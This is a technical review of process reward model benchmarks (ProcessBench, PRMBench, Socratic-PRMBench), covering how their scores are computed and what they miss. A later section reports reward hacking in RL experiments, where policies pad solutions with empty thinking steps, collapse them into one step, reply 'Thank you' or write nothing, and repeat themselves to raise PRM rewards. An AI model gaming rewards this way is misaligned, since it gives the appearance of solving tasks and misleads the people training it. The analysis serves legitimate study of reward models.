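*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, classifies errors by what the step was meant to do. It divides six reasoning patterns, inspired by Socrates, into 20 types of error.

| Pattern | Purpose of the step | Error types |
|---|---|---|
| Transformation | restate or abstract the problem | 2 |
| Decomposition | split the problem into parts | 3 |
| Regather | collect relevant facts and principles | 3 |
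| Deduction | draw a conclusion from a premise | 6 |
| Verification | check and correct earlier steps | 2 |
| Integration | combine earlier conclusions | 4 |

In one example, a solution to a differential equation never uses a given point to find the constant C. The omission occurs in step 2, which decomposes the problem, but a PRM flagged only step 5, a deduction affected by the omission. PRMBench could classify this as a missing condition, but that category wouldn't show that the error was in planning the solution.

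The construction relies even more on language models. GPT-4o rewrote 19,000 existing solutions so that each step was tagged with its pattern. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on the rewritten solutions to write in the same style, then had it solve problems from four mathematics datasets. They kept the solutions that had correct answers and in which GPT-4o approved every step. GPT-4o then inserted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked whether each altered solution was plausible and contained the intended error. Gemini accepted 92.7% of the items, which left 2,995.

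Three volunteers with at least bachelor's degrees checked a 10% sample and agreed with Gemini 93.3% of the time. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the sample included items that Gemini had rejected. If it did, and the volunteers accepted items about as often as Gemini did, they would have agreed about 86% of the time by chance. If it didn't, 93.3% is the share of Gemini's accepted items that the volunteers also accepted. In either case, the volunteers judged whole items, as in PRMBench.

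The categories look better organized, but the benchmark also mixes correctness with efficiency because it counts redundancy as an error in four of its six patterns. The effect on scores seems smaller than in PRMBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 51.6 on redundant decompositions and between 58.4 and 61.7 on the other decomposition errors. In PRMBench, the same PRM scored 49.0 on non-redundancy and 71.8 on empirical soundness. The smaller effect may be because Li and colleagues count irrelevant sub-problems and superfluous assumptions as redundant, and an added assumption can make a solution wrong.

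Error position is an even bigger problem here than in PRMBench. The first error comes at step 1.5 on average in transformation items and at step 7.2 in integration items, although both kinds of solution average 8.5 steps. ReasonEval-7B scored 50.9 on both types of transformation error and between 68.7 and 78.2 on integration errors. The model may be better at judging how a solution combines its conclusions than how it restates a problem, or it may just be better at judging steps near the end of a solution.

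### Inserted errors and errors that models make unprompted

Inserting errors gives a benchmark enough examples to score each error type separately, including types that might be rare in natural solutions. It also produces pairs of solutions, one with the error and one without, so a tester could measure how much lower a PRM scores the altered step than the original. This comparison would remove much of the effect of the PRM's general leniency and the problem's difficulty. With natural errors, someone would first have to write a corrected version of each solution.

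The main risk is that inserted errors contain clues that natural errors lack. The published example of step consistency has an especially obvious clue. The altered step begins "Incorrectly substitute" and mentions the correct expression, so a model can flag it without checking any algebra. If clues like this are common, the benchmark makes PRMs look better than they are. An automatic search for such wording would be an easy first check, although it would miss subtler differences between GPT-4o's style and that of the original PRM800K solutions.

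GPT-4o also knows the correct answer when it writes the error. In the product-of-cosines problem, the altered solution takes a detour, gets a wrong value, and then states the right answer without deriving it. A model that was actually confused would be unlikely to produce 1/8 at that point. Natural errors usually come from a gap in knowledge or an unnoticed slip, and they affect what the model writes next. A model that inserts an error on purpose has to imitate those effects.

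The mix of errors is also artificial. The eight categories with errors have nearly equal numbers of items, so overconfident mistakes count about as much as all other contradictions of established fact. This is fine for comparing abilities one at a time, but it gives a poor estimate of how many errors a PRM would catch in a model's ordinary output, where some types are surely much more common than others. Socratic-PRMBench has the further problem that its solutions come from a model trained to reason in a special format. Sun and colleagues contrast it on this point with benchmarks of ordinary model solutions.

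Some evidence suggests that detecting the two kinds of error requires related abilities. On PRMBench, o1-mini scored 68.8, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B 68.2 and Math-Shepherd 47.0, the same order as on ProcessBench's natural errors. But three models are too few to show much, the benchmarks use different measures, and Song and colleagues tested o1-mini on only 394 items. Although the order matches, o1-mini is well ahead of the Qwen PRM on ProcessBench but nearly tied with it on PRMBench.

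A better comparison would test the same PRMs on inserted and natural errors of the same type, at similar positions in solutions of similar length. *ToolPRMBench*, which tests PRMs on models that use tools, partly does this by including both isolated single-step errors and realistic failures from complete attempts at a task. For mathematics, researchers could sort a sample of ProcessBench's errors into PRMBench's categories, but the categories overlap, so annotators would probably disagree often. A coarser division into false statements, missing justifications and redundant steps would probably be more reliable.

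## From step labels to a benchmark score

A tester needs rules for comparing a PRM's numerical outputs with step labels, which mark steps as correct or incorrect. ProcessBench and PRMBench use different rules, and this choice can change which model scores higher.

### ProcessBench F1

For a PRM, a threshold first turns each step score into "accept" or "reject". The first rejected step becomes the PRM's answer, or −1 if it rejects none, and the answer counts only if it matches the label exactly. For each of the four subsets, Zheng and colleagues then calculate the accuracy E on erroneous solutions and the accuracy C on fully correct ones, and combine them:

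F1 = 2EC / (E + C)

The score is the harmonic mean of C and E, which stays close to the lower of the two. A model that accepts everything has C = 100% and E = 0%, so it scores 0.

The GSM8K subset has 207 erroneous and 193 correct solutions. Math-Shepherd found the exact first error in 32.4% of the erroneous ones (67 solutions) and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones (177). Its F1 is the harmonic mean of these two accuracies, 2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9, which is lower than their ordinary average of 62.

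The other 140 erroneous solutions all count as zero. In the cosine problem, where the label is 2, a PRM that answers 3 gets the same credit as one that answers 0 or finds no error. The 32.4% therefore doesn't show whether Math-Shepherd usually marks the error one step too late or finds no error.

A PRM can also give the erroneous step the lowest score and still miss it because of an earlier false alarm. Suppose a PRM scores the five cosine steps 0.98, 0.45, 0.12, 0.40 and 0.35. The false identity gets by far the lowest score, 0.12, but with a threshold of 0.5 the PRM's answer is step 1, which scored 0.45, and this counts as a miss.

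False alarms make a PRM more likely to reject a correct solution the more steps it has. If a PRM wrongly rejects 5% of correct steps, independently of each other, it will accept about 77% of correct solutions with 5.1 steps, the GSM8K average, but only 64% of those with 8.7 steps, the OlympiadBench average. Skywork-PRM-7B's acceptance of correct solutions fell further, from 82.9% on GSM8K to 31.9% on OlympiadBench. If its rate of false alarms per step had stayed the same as on GSM8K, the extra length would have lowered acceptance only to about 73%, so most of the fall has another cause.

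The harmonic mean also rewards a model for making its two accuracies more equal. Pisano and Navigli trained a PRM on PRM800K as a regressor, predicting a graded value for each step, and compared it with the classifier that Zheng and colleagues had trained from the same base model and dataset, with neutral steps counted as correct. Each cell below gives the classifier's result first and the regressor's second. The last column is simple arithmetic.

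| Subset | Errors located | Correct solutions accepted | F1 | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.1 / 58.0 | 95.3 / 89.6 | 68.2 / 70.4 | 74.2 / 73.8 |
| MATH | 48.0 / 60.8 | 90.1 / 74.4 | 62.6 / 66.9 | 69.1 / 67.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 35.7 / 48.4 | 87.3 / 56.0 | 50.7 / 52.0 | 61.5 / 52.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 29.8 / 49.7 | 86.3 / 57.3 | 44.3 / 53.2 | 58.1 / 53.5 |

The regressor has a higher F1 and a lower ordinary average than the classifier on all four subsets. Pisano and Navigli conclude that regression is the better way to train on labels with more than two values. But the regressor is much stricter, and the classifier might have gained as much F1 from a higher threshold, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from better judgement.

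One reason to prefer F1 to the ordinary average is that the average gives 50% to a model that accepts everything. But how many false alarms are acceptable for one more located error depends on what the PRM is for and can't be determined by a formula alone, so the two accuracies are more informative than F1 by itself.

The overall ProcessBench score is the average of the F1 scores on its four subsets. The other three subsets each have two and a half times as many solutions as GSM8K, so each GSM8K solution has that much more weight in the average. Math-Shepherd's overall score is 31.5, but it would be about 28 if all 3,400 solutions were pooled.

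Judging by the average solution lengths, guessing uniformly among the n + 1 possible answers for an n-step solution would give an overall score of about 13. Three of the small language models tested as critics scored lower. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (5.1) and Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct (11.1) rejected nearly every correct solution, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct (6.7) accepted nearly all of them but located very few errors.

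### PRMScore and its baselines

PRMBench labels every step, so it can use F1 in the usual sense, as the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For erroneous steps, precision is the share of rejected steps that really are labelled wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the model rejects. F1 on correct steps works the same way for accepted steps. The benchmark's main score combines the two:

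PRMScore = w₁ × F1(erroneous steps) + w₂ × F1(correct steps)

Song and colleagues write that they chose the weights to separate models as much as possible, but they do not give the values with the formula. Their detailed results imply that both weights are 0.5. For example, Gemini-2.0-thinking has F1 values of 47.8 and 89.7, which average 68.75, and its PRMScore is 68.8. The same calculation gives the other models' scores.

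An average item has 13.4 steps, of which only 2.1 (about 16%) are wrong, so a model can get a respectable F1 on correct steps without evaluating any steps. The scores below are calculated from these two averages and are not published results.

| Strategy | F1, erroneous steps | F1, correct steps | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every step | 0 | 91.5 | 46 |
| Flip a coin for each step | 23.9 | 62.8 | 43 |
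| Reject 16% of steps at random | 15.7 | 84.3 | 50 |
| Reject every step | 27.1 | 0 | 14 |

Rejecting steps at random gives a PRMScore of at most 50. Reaching 50 requires knowing how common errors are, because the rejection rate must match the error rate. Song and colleagues list random guessing with 50% accuracy on both correct and incorrect steps and a PRMScore of 50.0. These figures are inconsistent, because a guesser with those accuracies rejects half of all steps at random and would score 43.

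This weakens their claim that some models do worse than random guessing. Three models in their main results score below 50, but all three beat both a coin flip and accepting every step. Two of them are MetaMath models, which are general language models tuned for mathematics and prompted as critics. The last column gives the score for rejecting the same share of steps at random, also calculated.

| Model | Wrong steps rejected | Correct steps rejected | PRMScore | Random rejection at the same rate |
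|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 61.1% | 48.5% | 47.0 | 43.2 |
| MetaMath-13B | 6.3% | 5.6% | 49.4 | 48.7 |
| MetaMath-7B | 9.1% | 9.1% | 49.7 | 49.5 |

MetaMath-7B rejects correct and wrong steps equally often, so its verdicts provide no information about errors. Math-Shepherd's verdicts provide some, but it has the lowest PRMScore of the three because it rejects half of all steps. Near the bottom of the scale, PRMScore therefore mostly measures how well a model's rejection rate suits the benchmark.

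The baselines also shift with the share of wrong steps. In PRMBench-STEM, the science extension, 36–37% of steps are wrong, and a PRM that accepts every step would score about 39, compared with 46 on the original benchmark. Song and colleagues report that PRMs do worse on the extension, which is true on average, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B rose from 68.2 to between 71.1 and 73.7. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, which accepts nearly every step, fell from 54.2 to about 47 in biology and chemistry. A lenient PRM would score lower on the extension even if it judged science as well as mathematics.

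The same caution applies to scores for single categories. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B scores 46.4 for detecting redundancy, but accepting every step in that category would score 46.5, so its score is not evidence of partial success.

### Thresholds

The largest discrepancy in the PRMBench results is for Skywork-PRM-7B. Song and colleagues give it a PRMScore of 65.1 in their main results, level with the best PRMs of its size, but 36.2 in an analysis of bias, where it comes last. The scores for empirical soundness conflict similarly, with 69.4 in the main results and 36.7 in the detailed results.

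| Skywork-PRM-7B, all categories | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the higher score | 88.5% | 42.7% | 65.1 |
| With the lower score | 30.1% | 79.7% | 36.2 |

The most likely explanation is that the threshold changed. In the lower-scoring version, the PRM catches nearly twice as many errors but also rejects most of the correct steps, as it would with a stricter threshold. This is an inference from the accuracies, since Song and colleagues say only that they used each model's specified threshold. The smaller Skywork PRM shows the same pattern. For both models, the detailed results match the main ones in four of the eight categories with errors and are far lower in the other four. The researchers seem to have updated only some of the results.

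If changing the threshold can move one PRM from last place to the top group, comparing PRMs also means comparing their thresholds. The same two Skywork models output graded scores, so Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each model its highest F1 on GSM8K and kept it for the other subsets. The GSM8K result is therefore slightly inflated, because the same labels were used to set the threshold and test the model. The other PRMs already classified steps as correct or incorrect, so they were not tuned this way.

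ProcessBench also reports an upper bound on F1, found by choosing the best threshold for each subset separately. For Skywork-PRM-7B, this raised F1 from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, from 22.9 to 27.1 on OlympiadBench and from 21.0 to 23.1 on Omni-MATH. A bad threshold therefore explains little of the model's weakness on hard problems. This check is useful because it shows how much a different threshold could have changed the conclusion.

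Others fix the cut-off in advance. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, for example, rejects any step with a score below 0.5. That prevents tuning on the test labels, but 0.5 means different things for different PRMs. If a PRM was trained on human verdicts, a score of 0.5 means roughly that the step is as likely to be right as wrong. If it was trained on the share of successful continuations, the same score means that half of the continuations from that step reach the right answer. On a hard problem, a correct step might lead to the right answer only 30% of the time, and the fixed cut-off would reject it.

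A verdict also discards everything else in the score, since 0.49 and 0.01 both count as rejections. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, trained a PRM with two outputs per step, an estimated chance of success μ and a concentration κ that shows how firmly the model holds that estimate. The uncertainty of a step's score is

σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

A step with μ = 0.45 has σ = 0.22 if κ is 4, and σ = 0.05 if κ is 99. A threshold of 0.5 rejects the step in both cases, although the first score is much less certain than the second. On VisualProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning about images with human step labels, the new PRMs scored between 0.6 points lower and 1.2 points higher than ordinary ones trained on the same data. The benchmark uses only thresholded verdicts, so a PRM could not have scored higher by indicating which of its scores were reliable.

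One remedy is to set the threshold on separate labelled data and keep it fixed. Another is to report a measure that needs no threshold, such as how often a PRM scores a correct step above an incorrect one, which Lee and colleagues used. That would have given Skywork-PRM-7B a single result regardless of the testers' cut-off. But this measure wouldn't show whether one threshold works across problems of different difficulty, which anyone who uses verdicts needs to know.

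### Critics and PRMs under different conditions

Critic models need no threshold on ProcessBench because they return the index directly. They also see the whole solution and can write out their reasoning before answering. Zheng and colleagues attribute the critic models' advantage over PRMs to this reasoning. The PRMs tested have to produce a score in a single pass.

The open critics also had the advantage of a vote, since Zheng and colleagues sampled eight answers from each and took the most common one. With the vote, the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview averaged 71.5, the highest score among the open models. With a single answer, produced by always choosing the most probable next token, its four F1 values average 49.1. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 in one pass, which is 15 points below QwQ's score with the vote and 7 points above its score without it.

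QwQ is an extreme case, which may be because always choosing the most probable token works poorly for reasoning models. The vote raised Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct only from 58.5 to 61.2. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 87.9 without a vote, so the best critics seem to be better at this task. But the comparison doesn't show how much of their lead would remain if a PRM could use as much computation on each solution.

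PRMBench gives critic models two worked examples in the prompt, and PRMs get no equivalent. Without the examples, GPT-4o's score rose from 66.8 to 68.1, while Gemini-2.0-thinking's fell from 68.8 to 67.8. GPT-4o is therefore two points behind Gemini with the official two-example prompt and slightly ahead without examples. Differences this small are not enough to show which model is the better judge.

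It is reasonable to test a critic and a PRM the way people would use each. Someone choosing a tool wants to know how good the whole system is, including the votes, and what it costs to run. For a claim about PRM training, a fairer comparison would give both models the same base, the same text and similar computation.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

PRMBench's altered solutions come from both the training and test sets of PRM800K, so a PRM trained on that dataset may have seen the originals. Contamination is a milder concern for ProcessBench, because its MATH subset shares some problems with PRM800K but its solutions come from other models. A PRM might have learned how to approach a particular problem without having seen the solution it has to judge.

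Deleting the shared problems from the training data is enough to remove the direct overlap with ProcessBench. Zheng and colleagues did this before training their own PRM. Pisano and Navigli took the same approach for ProcessBench, but for PRMBench they leave out every model they know was trained on PRM800K.

Song and colleagues made no such exclusion. Their main results include Llemma-PRM800k-7B, whose name indicates that it was trained on PRM800K. It scored only 52.0, compared with 50.5 for a version trained on other data. Exposure to the original solutions therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, but it could still distort a comparison in either direction.

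Exclusion also depends on what developers disclose. The two outside PRMs that remain in Pisano and Navigli's PRMBench comparison are Skywork-PRM-7B, whose developers have published no details of its training, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained on a private dataset. The rule therefore removes models whose developers disclosed using PRM800K but keeps these two, for which outsiders cannot rule out overlap. New items made from solutions that were never public would be a better test.

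### What scores in 2026 can still show

Pisano and Navigli tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with and without data from planning problems added to its training. It scores 73.6 on ProcessBench and 67.5 on PRMBench with those data, and 73.5 and 65.5 without them. The ProcessBench difference is far too small to be meaningful. The PRMBench gain comes from erroneous steps, on which F1 rises from 39.4 to 44.2, while F1 on correct steps falls from 91.5 to 90.9.

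(The same comparison gives Skywork-PRM-7B category scores of 81.7, 56.6 and 90.1 on PRMBench. These are identical to its overall accuracy, first-error accuracy and similarity in the detailed results of Song and colleagues, so they probably come from the wrong columns. The category averages there are 59.6, 68.5 and 73.3.)

General models score higher on ProcessBench. In 2026 tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, three Claude models scored just under 85. With only 3,400 solutions, scores in this range have a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the three models is not informative.

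Wrong labels could account for some of the remaining gap to 100. Suppose a perfect judge accepts every correct solution but disagrees with the benchmark wherever a label marks the wrong step. If 10% of the labels on erroneous solutions are wrong, this judge will score 94.7. For it to score only 87.9, as o1-mini does, about 22% of them would have to be wrong. That seems high for labels on which three experts agreed, but nobody has measured the rate. A model that scores 90 might be a better judge than one that scores 85, or it might only share more of the annotators' labeling habits.

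This doubt hardly affects scores in the seventies. Wrong labels would have to be much more common to explain a PRM's score of 73, and other models have scored much higher on the same labels. ProcessBench scores can still separate weak PRMs from strong ones.

Label error matters less to the overall level of PRMBench scores than to the order of the models. GPT-4o seems to have marked too many steps as errors in the product-of-cosines item. Even if it did so throughout the benchmark, and half of all the error labels were on sound steps, a perfect judge who rejected only the truly wrong steps would still get a PRMScore of about 81. The best models in the original tests scored 68.8, so most of their shortfall must have other causes, such as missed errors, false alarms or a different view of redundancy. But many of the models are within two or three points of each other, and far less labelling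 error could change their order.

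## Whether benchmark scores capture the errors that matter for training

Within each subset of ProcessBench, every missed error counts equally against a PRM's score. In training, one missed error can be harmless while another spreads through the policy's solutions. A missed error does damage if the policy makes that kind of error and gets more reward for it than for the correct alternative. Benchmark scores measure neither condition, so showing that a higher score means better training requires separate evidence. Much of that evidence concerns a related task, choosing among finished solutions, and less of it comes from reinforcement learning.

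### When a missed error affects training

Suppose a policy can answer the cosine problem with either of two solutions. In the correct one, the PRM scores four routine steps at 0.95 each and the step that uses the identity cos θ = cos(360° − θ) at 0.80. The other solution replaces that step with the false identity from math-22. The table compares several solutions under three rules for combining step scores. All the scores are invented. An "empty" step is a remark such as "Let me continue", scored at 0.95.

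| Solution | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.60 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| False identity, which the PRM passes (0.95) | 4.75 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| False identity, which the PRM catches (0.10) | 3.90 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Caught false identity plus three empty steps | 6.75 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Only the words "Thank you." (0.95) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

None of the rules ranks the correct solution first. The sum is highest for the padded solution, even though the PRM caught its error, because one empty step more than offsets the loss. The product and the minimum stay low after a caught error, regardless of padding. But both are higher for the solution with the false identity, which the PRM passed, than for the correct solution, and at least as high again for "Thank you." A benchmark of step labels would reveal only the failure to catch the false identity. It would miss the padding problem,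 which comes from the summing rule, and ProcessBench wouldn't test "Thank you." because it includes only attempted solutions.

The harm done by an error the PRM passes depends on what the policy writes. Suppose each training update multiplies the odds of the false solution over the correct one by e^Δ, where Δ is the false solution's reward minus the correct one's. Under the minimum rule, Δ is 0.15 when the PRM passes the false identity. A policy that starts with the false identity in 1% of its solutions would use it in more than half after 31 updates. If the PRM gave the false identity the same 0.80 as the true one, the share would stay at 1%, although a benchmark would still count a miss. If the policy never wrote the false identity, training could not reinforce it.

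The pattern of misses can therefore matter more than their number. Suppose PRM A misses 20% of errors, scattered unpredictably, and PRM B misses 5%, including every use of one false identity. If both accept 95% of correct solutions and locate every error they don't miss, their ProcessBench F1 scores are 86.9 and 95.0. With the scores used above, PRM A gives a false step 0.27 on average, compared with 0.80 for the correct step, so the policy learns to avoid the false step. But the policy learns to use the false identity under PRM B, which always gives it 0.95. PRM A is safer only as long as the policy can't find wordings of false steps that PRM A reliably misses.

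Random mistakes in a PRM's training labels shrink the gap between the scores it gives correct and incorrect steps, but correct steps still score higher on average. If annotators or rollouts consistently label one kind of incorrect step as correct, the PRM learns to score that kind highly.

Checking the final answer changes which errors matter. If a correct answer earns one extra point, the correct solution gets 1.80 under the minimum rule, while the solution whose false identity the PRM passed still gets 0.95. But if a second sign error cancels the first, the false solution also ends with n = 152, earns the extra point, and again scores higher than the correct one. When training already checks answers, a PRM is most needed to catch wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. PRMs trained on rollout labels tend to miss those steps.

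### Summed and minimum rewards in reinforcement learning

The choice of rule made a large difference when *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a real PRM to reward policies. The paper's PRM, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on PRM800K, scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, one point more than the PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained on the same human labels.

In reinforcement learning, the return of a step is the reward that the algorithm attributes to it, before any comparison with other solutions. The usual return adds the step's own reward to all later ones, sometimes with a discount for distant steps. Cheng and colleagues use a minimum instead. If step w has the lowest reward in the solution, the return of step t is

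Gₜ = min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

To implement this, they rescale each reward,

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and then add up the rescaled rewards in the usual way. A low temperature T puts almost all the weight on the lowest reward.

In their published example, the policy writes three steps of preliminary thinking and six of solution. The PRM gives negative rewards to the wrong steps (5, 7, 8 and 9).

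| Step | PRM reward | Return with sum | Return with minimum form (T = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (wrong) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (wrong) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (wrong) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (wrong) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

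The PRM scored every step sensibly, but the sum gives large positive returns to the thinking steps in a failed solution and negative returns to all the steps that work toward an answer, including the correct ones. A policy trained this way can raise its reward by producing thinking steps without ever solving the problem. With the minimum form, every return is negative, and the first wrong step gets the lowest.

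The returns for the early steps depend on the temperature. Cheng and colleagues trained with T = 0.1, which would give each of the first five steps in this example a return of about −0.66. The four sound steps would then be penalized as much as the first wrong one. Part of the original case for PRMs was that they could credit the good steps of a failed attempt, and this setting would lose that advantage.

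The researchers trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over five sets of competition and university problems.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.5% |
| Final answers only | 48.3% |
| PRM only, minimum form | 49.3% |
| PRM, plus final answers for a tenth of the problems, minimum form | 53.3% |
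| PRM with or without final answers, sum | around 30% at step 80 |

Both runs with summed rewards collapsed at step 25. The runs with the minimum form remained stable for more than 200 steps and reached the same accuracy on MATH as the final-answer reward in about 30% as many steps. Both methods used the same PRM, which scored 57.5 on ProcessBench. A benchmark score therefore can't predict the result of training unless one also knows how the algorithm uses the step rewards.

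The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks because 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over rewarding final answers alone come from AMC23, a set of 40 problems on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On AIME 2024, the combined reward did slightly worse. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved checkpoint of each run, which tends to inflate the scores of runs whose accuracy fluctuates. The collapse under summed rewards is much too large for either problem to explain.

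### Reward hacking that step labels don't cover

Even with the minimum form, every run that used only the PRM ended in reward hacking. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run, it began at step 270, when the share of correct answers fell sharply while the PRM's rewards kept rising. Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking in their experiments.

In the first case, the policy thinks but doesn't solve the problem, as in the example above. The PRM's scores were probably consistent with its training labels, since developers usually count PRM800K's neutral steps as correct. That makes sense when the label only means that a step contains no mistake, but when rewards are summed, the policy can increase its total by writing more remarks.

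In the second, the policy writes its whole solution as one very long step. This came from the baseline, the average that the algorithm subtracts to see whether a solution did better than others. One version subtracted the average step reward once for every step. Of two solutions with the same total reward, the one with more steps then lost more. No change to the step labels would have prevented this, because the bias depended on the number of steps. (In ExpRL, headings disappeared for a different reason, but the step rewards became useless in the same way.)

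In the third kind of reward hacking, the policy replies "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or writes nothing. The PRM scores each sentence based only on the text so far, so its score for the first sentence can't reflect the fact that no solution will follow. This is an extreme form of the problem with omitted justifications. Cheng and colleagues call this kind of hacking inevitable with current PRM designs. They addressed it by adding a reward for correct final answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems.

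Checking final answers didn't always prevent training from collapsing. In a further run with Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers doubled the PRM's rewards and kept the answer check. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions with right answers appeared, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Giving these solutions no reward for their answers hardly helped, because the policy learned to repeat itself in ways that the automatic measure of repetition didn't detect. The PRM didn't detect the repetition either, which the researchers attribute to the lack of such patterns in its training data.

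Song and colleagues' PRMBench results for the same PRM contained a warning sign of this failure. The PRM ranked third among the specialised PRMs, with an overall score of 65.3, but in the redundancy category it flagged 5.2% of the redundant steps and 4.8% of the other steps, so it hardly distinguished between them. This is only one case, and endless repetition is much cruder than the redundant steps in PRMBench, but the result is a good reason to check scores for separate error types, not just the overall score, before training.

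ProcessBench does not detect this problem, since its rules don't count repeating a true statement as an error. Its solutions also come from models that weren't trained against the PRM under test. Liu and colleagues note that many reward models, especially those that output only a score, become less accurate when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. Training can change the format greatly, so a benchmark score describes the PRM best at the start of training. Annotators could check for later problems by labeling solutions from several points in a training run.

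### Combining step scores when choosing an answer

Choosing among finished solutions is less demanding for a PRM than training, because the policy doesn't adapt to the PRM. But how step scores are combined matters here too. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), by an independent researcher outside the ProcessBench team, studies the effect of deleting a step from a solution.

Suppose a PRM scores four steps 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and someone deletes the third. If the other scores don't change, the combined scores change as follows.

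| Rule | All four steps | Third step deleted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.454 | 0.648 | 42.9% |
| Geometric mean | 0.821 | 0.865 | 5.4% |
| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.8 | 14.3% |
| Last step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |

Deleting a step with a score below 1 raises the product of the step scores, whether or not the argument needs that step. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, corrects for length, so it rises only if the deleted score was below the original mean. However, a PRM might give later steps lower scores because a step is missing, which could cancel the increase.

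Zheng took groups of 32 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, all written by QwQ-32B-Preview, and replaced one solution in each group with an edited one that lacked a necessary step. Seven scoring models rated the solutions before and after the replacement, and Zheng counted how often the selected solution changed. In all 14 combinations of model and problem set, the selection changed more often when solutions were ranked by the product of their step scores than by the geometric mean. The difference averaged 9.6 percentage points, ranged from 0.7 to 26.7, and was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 combinations.

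The effect was small for the Qwen PRM, one of the stronger models on ProcessBench. After Zheng removed cases in which the replacement itself could have caused a change, the selection changed on 12 of 397 GSM8K problems with the product and on 7 with the geometric mean. On MATH, it changed on 17 and 11 of 302 problems, respectively. The difference between the product and the geometric mean is not significant on either dataset in an exact test.

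The missing steps damage the written argument but usually don't change the final answer, so a test of answer accuracy would barely detect them. The unedited groups give an idea of how much such a test can miss. Selecting solutions by the product and by the geometric mean of the Qwen PRM's scores gave different choices on 216 of 500 MATH problems, yet the two methods got 372 and 369 right answers. In 149 of the 216 disagreements, both chosen answers were correct. One solution wasn't necessarily better than the other, though. In a related study of natural solutions, human judges mostly had no preference between the two choices in 374 of 420 comparisons.

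Rewarding a policy directly with the product of its step scores would give it an incentive to leave out steps. Zheng tested only answer selection, so those results provide no evidence that a policy would learn to do this. Because of the incentive, though, a PRM's ability to detect missing steps could matter more in training than in selection.

### PRMBench compared with best-of-8

Song and colleagues compared PRMBench scores directly with success at choosing answers. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote eight solutions per problem, and each PRM selected the one with the highest product of step scores. The researchers then used Somers' D to measure how well the two rankings of PRMs agreed. For every pair of PRMs, one checks whether the PRM with the higher PRMScore also selects more right answers. With C pairs in the same order and R pairs in reversed order,

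D = (C − R) / (number of pairs with different PRMScores).

A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, −1 means that one reverses the other, and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison | Models | Problem sets | Somers' D | Spread of best-of-8 scores (standard deviation) | Spread of PRMScores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMs, main text | 7 | 2 | −0.05 | 0.81 | 6.40 |
| PRMs, appendix | 13 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 6.41 |
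| General models as judges | 13 | 4, with 200 problems each | −0.15 | 0.91 | 7.02 |

Song and colleagues emphasise the correlation of −0.05 and conclude that step-level and outcome-level tests are inconsistent. But seven PRMs make only 21 pairs, of which 10 are in the same order on both tests and 11 are reversed. In the larger comparison in the appendix, 50 pairs are in the same order and 28 are reversed.

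None of these values differs clearly from zero. If two rankings of n models were unrelated and had no ties, the standard error of Somers' D would be

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))),

which is 0.32 for 7 models and 0.21 for 13. A value of 0.28 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, but it is also compatible with a fairly strong relation. It would take about 25 PRMs for a value of 0.28 to reach the usual threshold for significance. Even this is optimistic, because the formula treats the PRMs as independent, and the 13 include several from the same developers, such as two from Skywork and three Llemma models.

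The best-of-8 scores also vary very little. The 13 PRMs average between 82.6% and 84.4% correct answers, while their PRMScores range from 47.0 to 68.2. On GSM8K, the best-of-8 scores range only from 95.8% to 97.1%, so a few problems can change the ranking. For the general models, the standard deviation of 0.91 is smaller than the sampling error of about 1.3 points on each average. The error in comparing two models is probably less than 1.3 points, since they all judged the same solutions.

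The small range might mean that the PRMs are equally good at selection, or that none of them contributes much. The published comparison includes a majority vote and the share of problems where at least one of the eight answers is right, but not the accuracy of picking an answer at random, which would distinguish these explanations.

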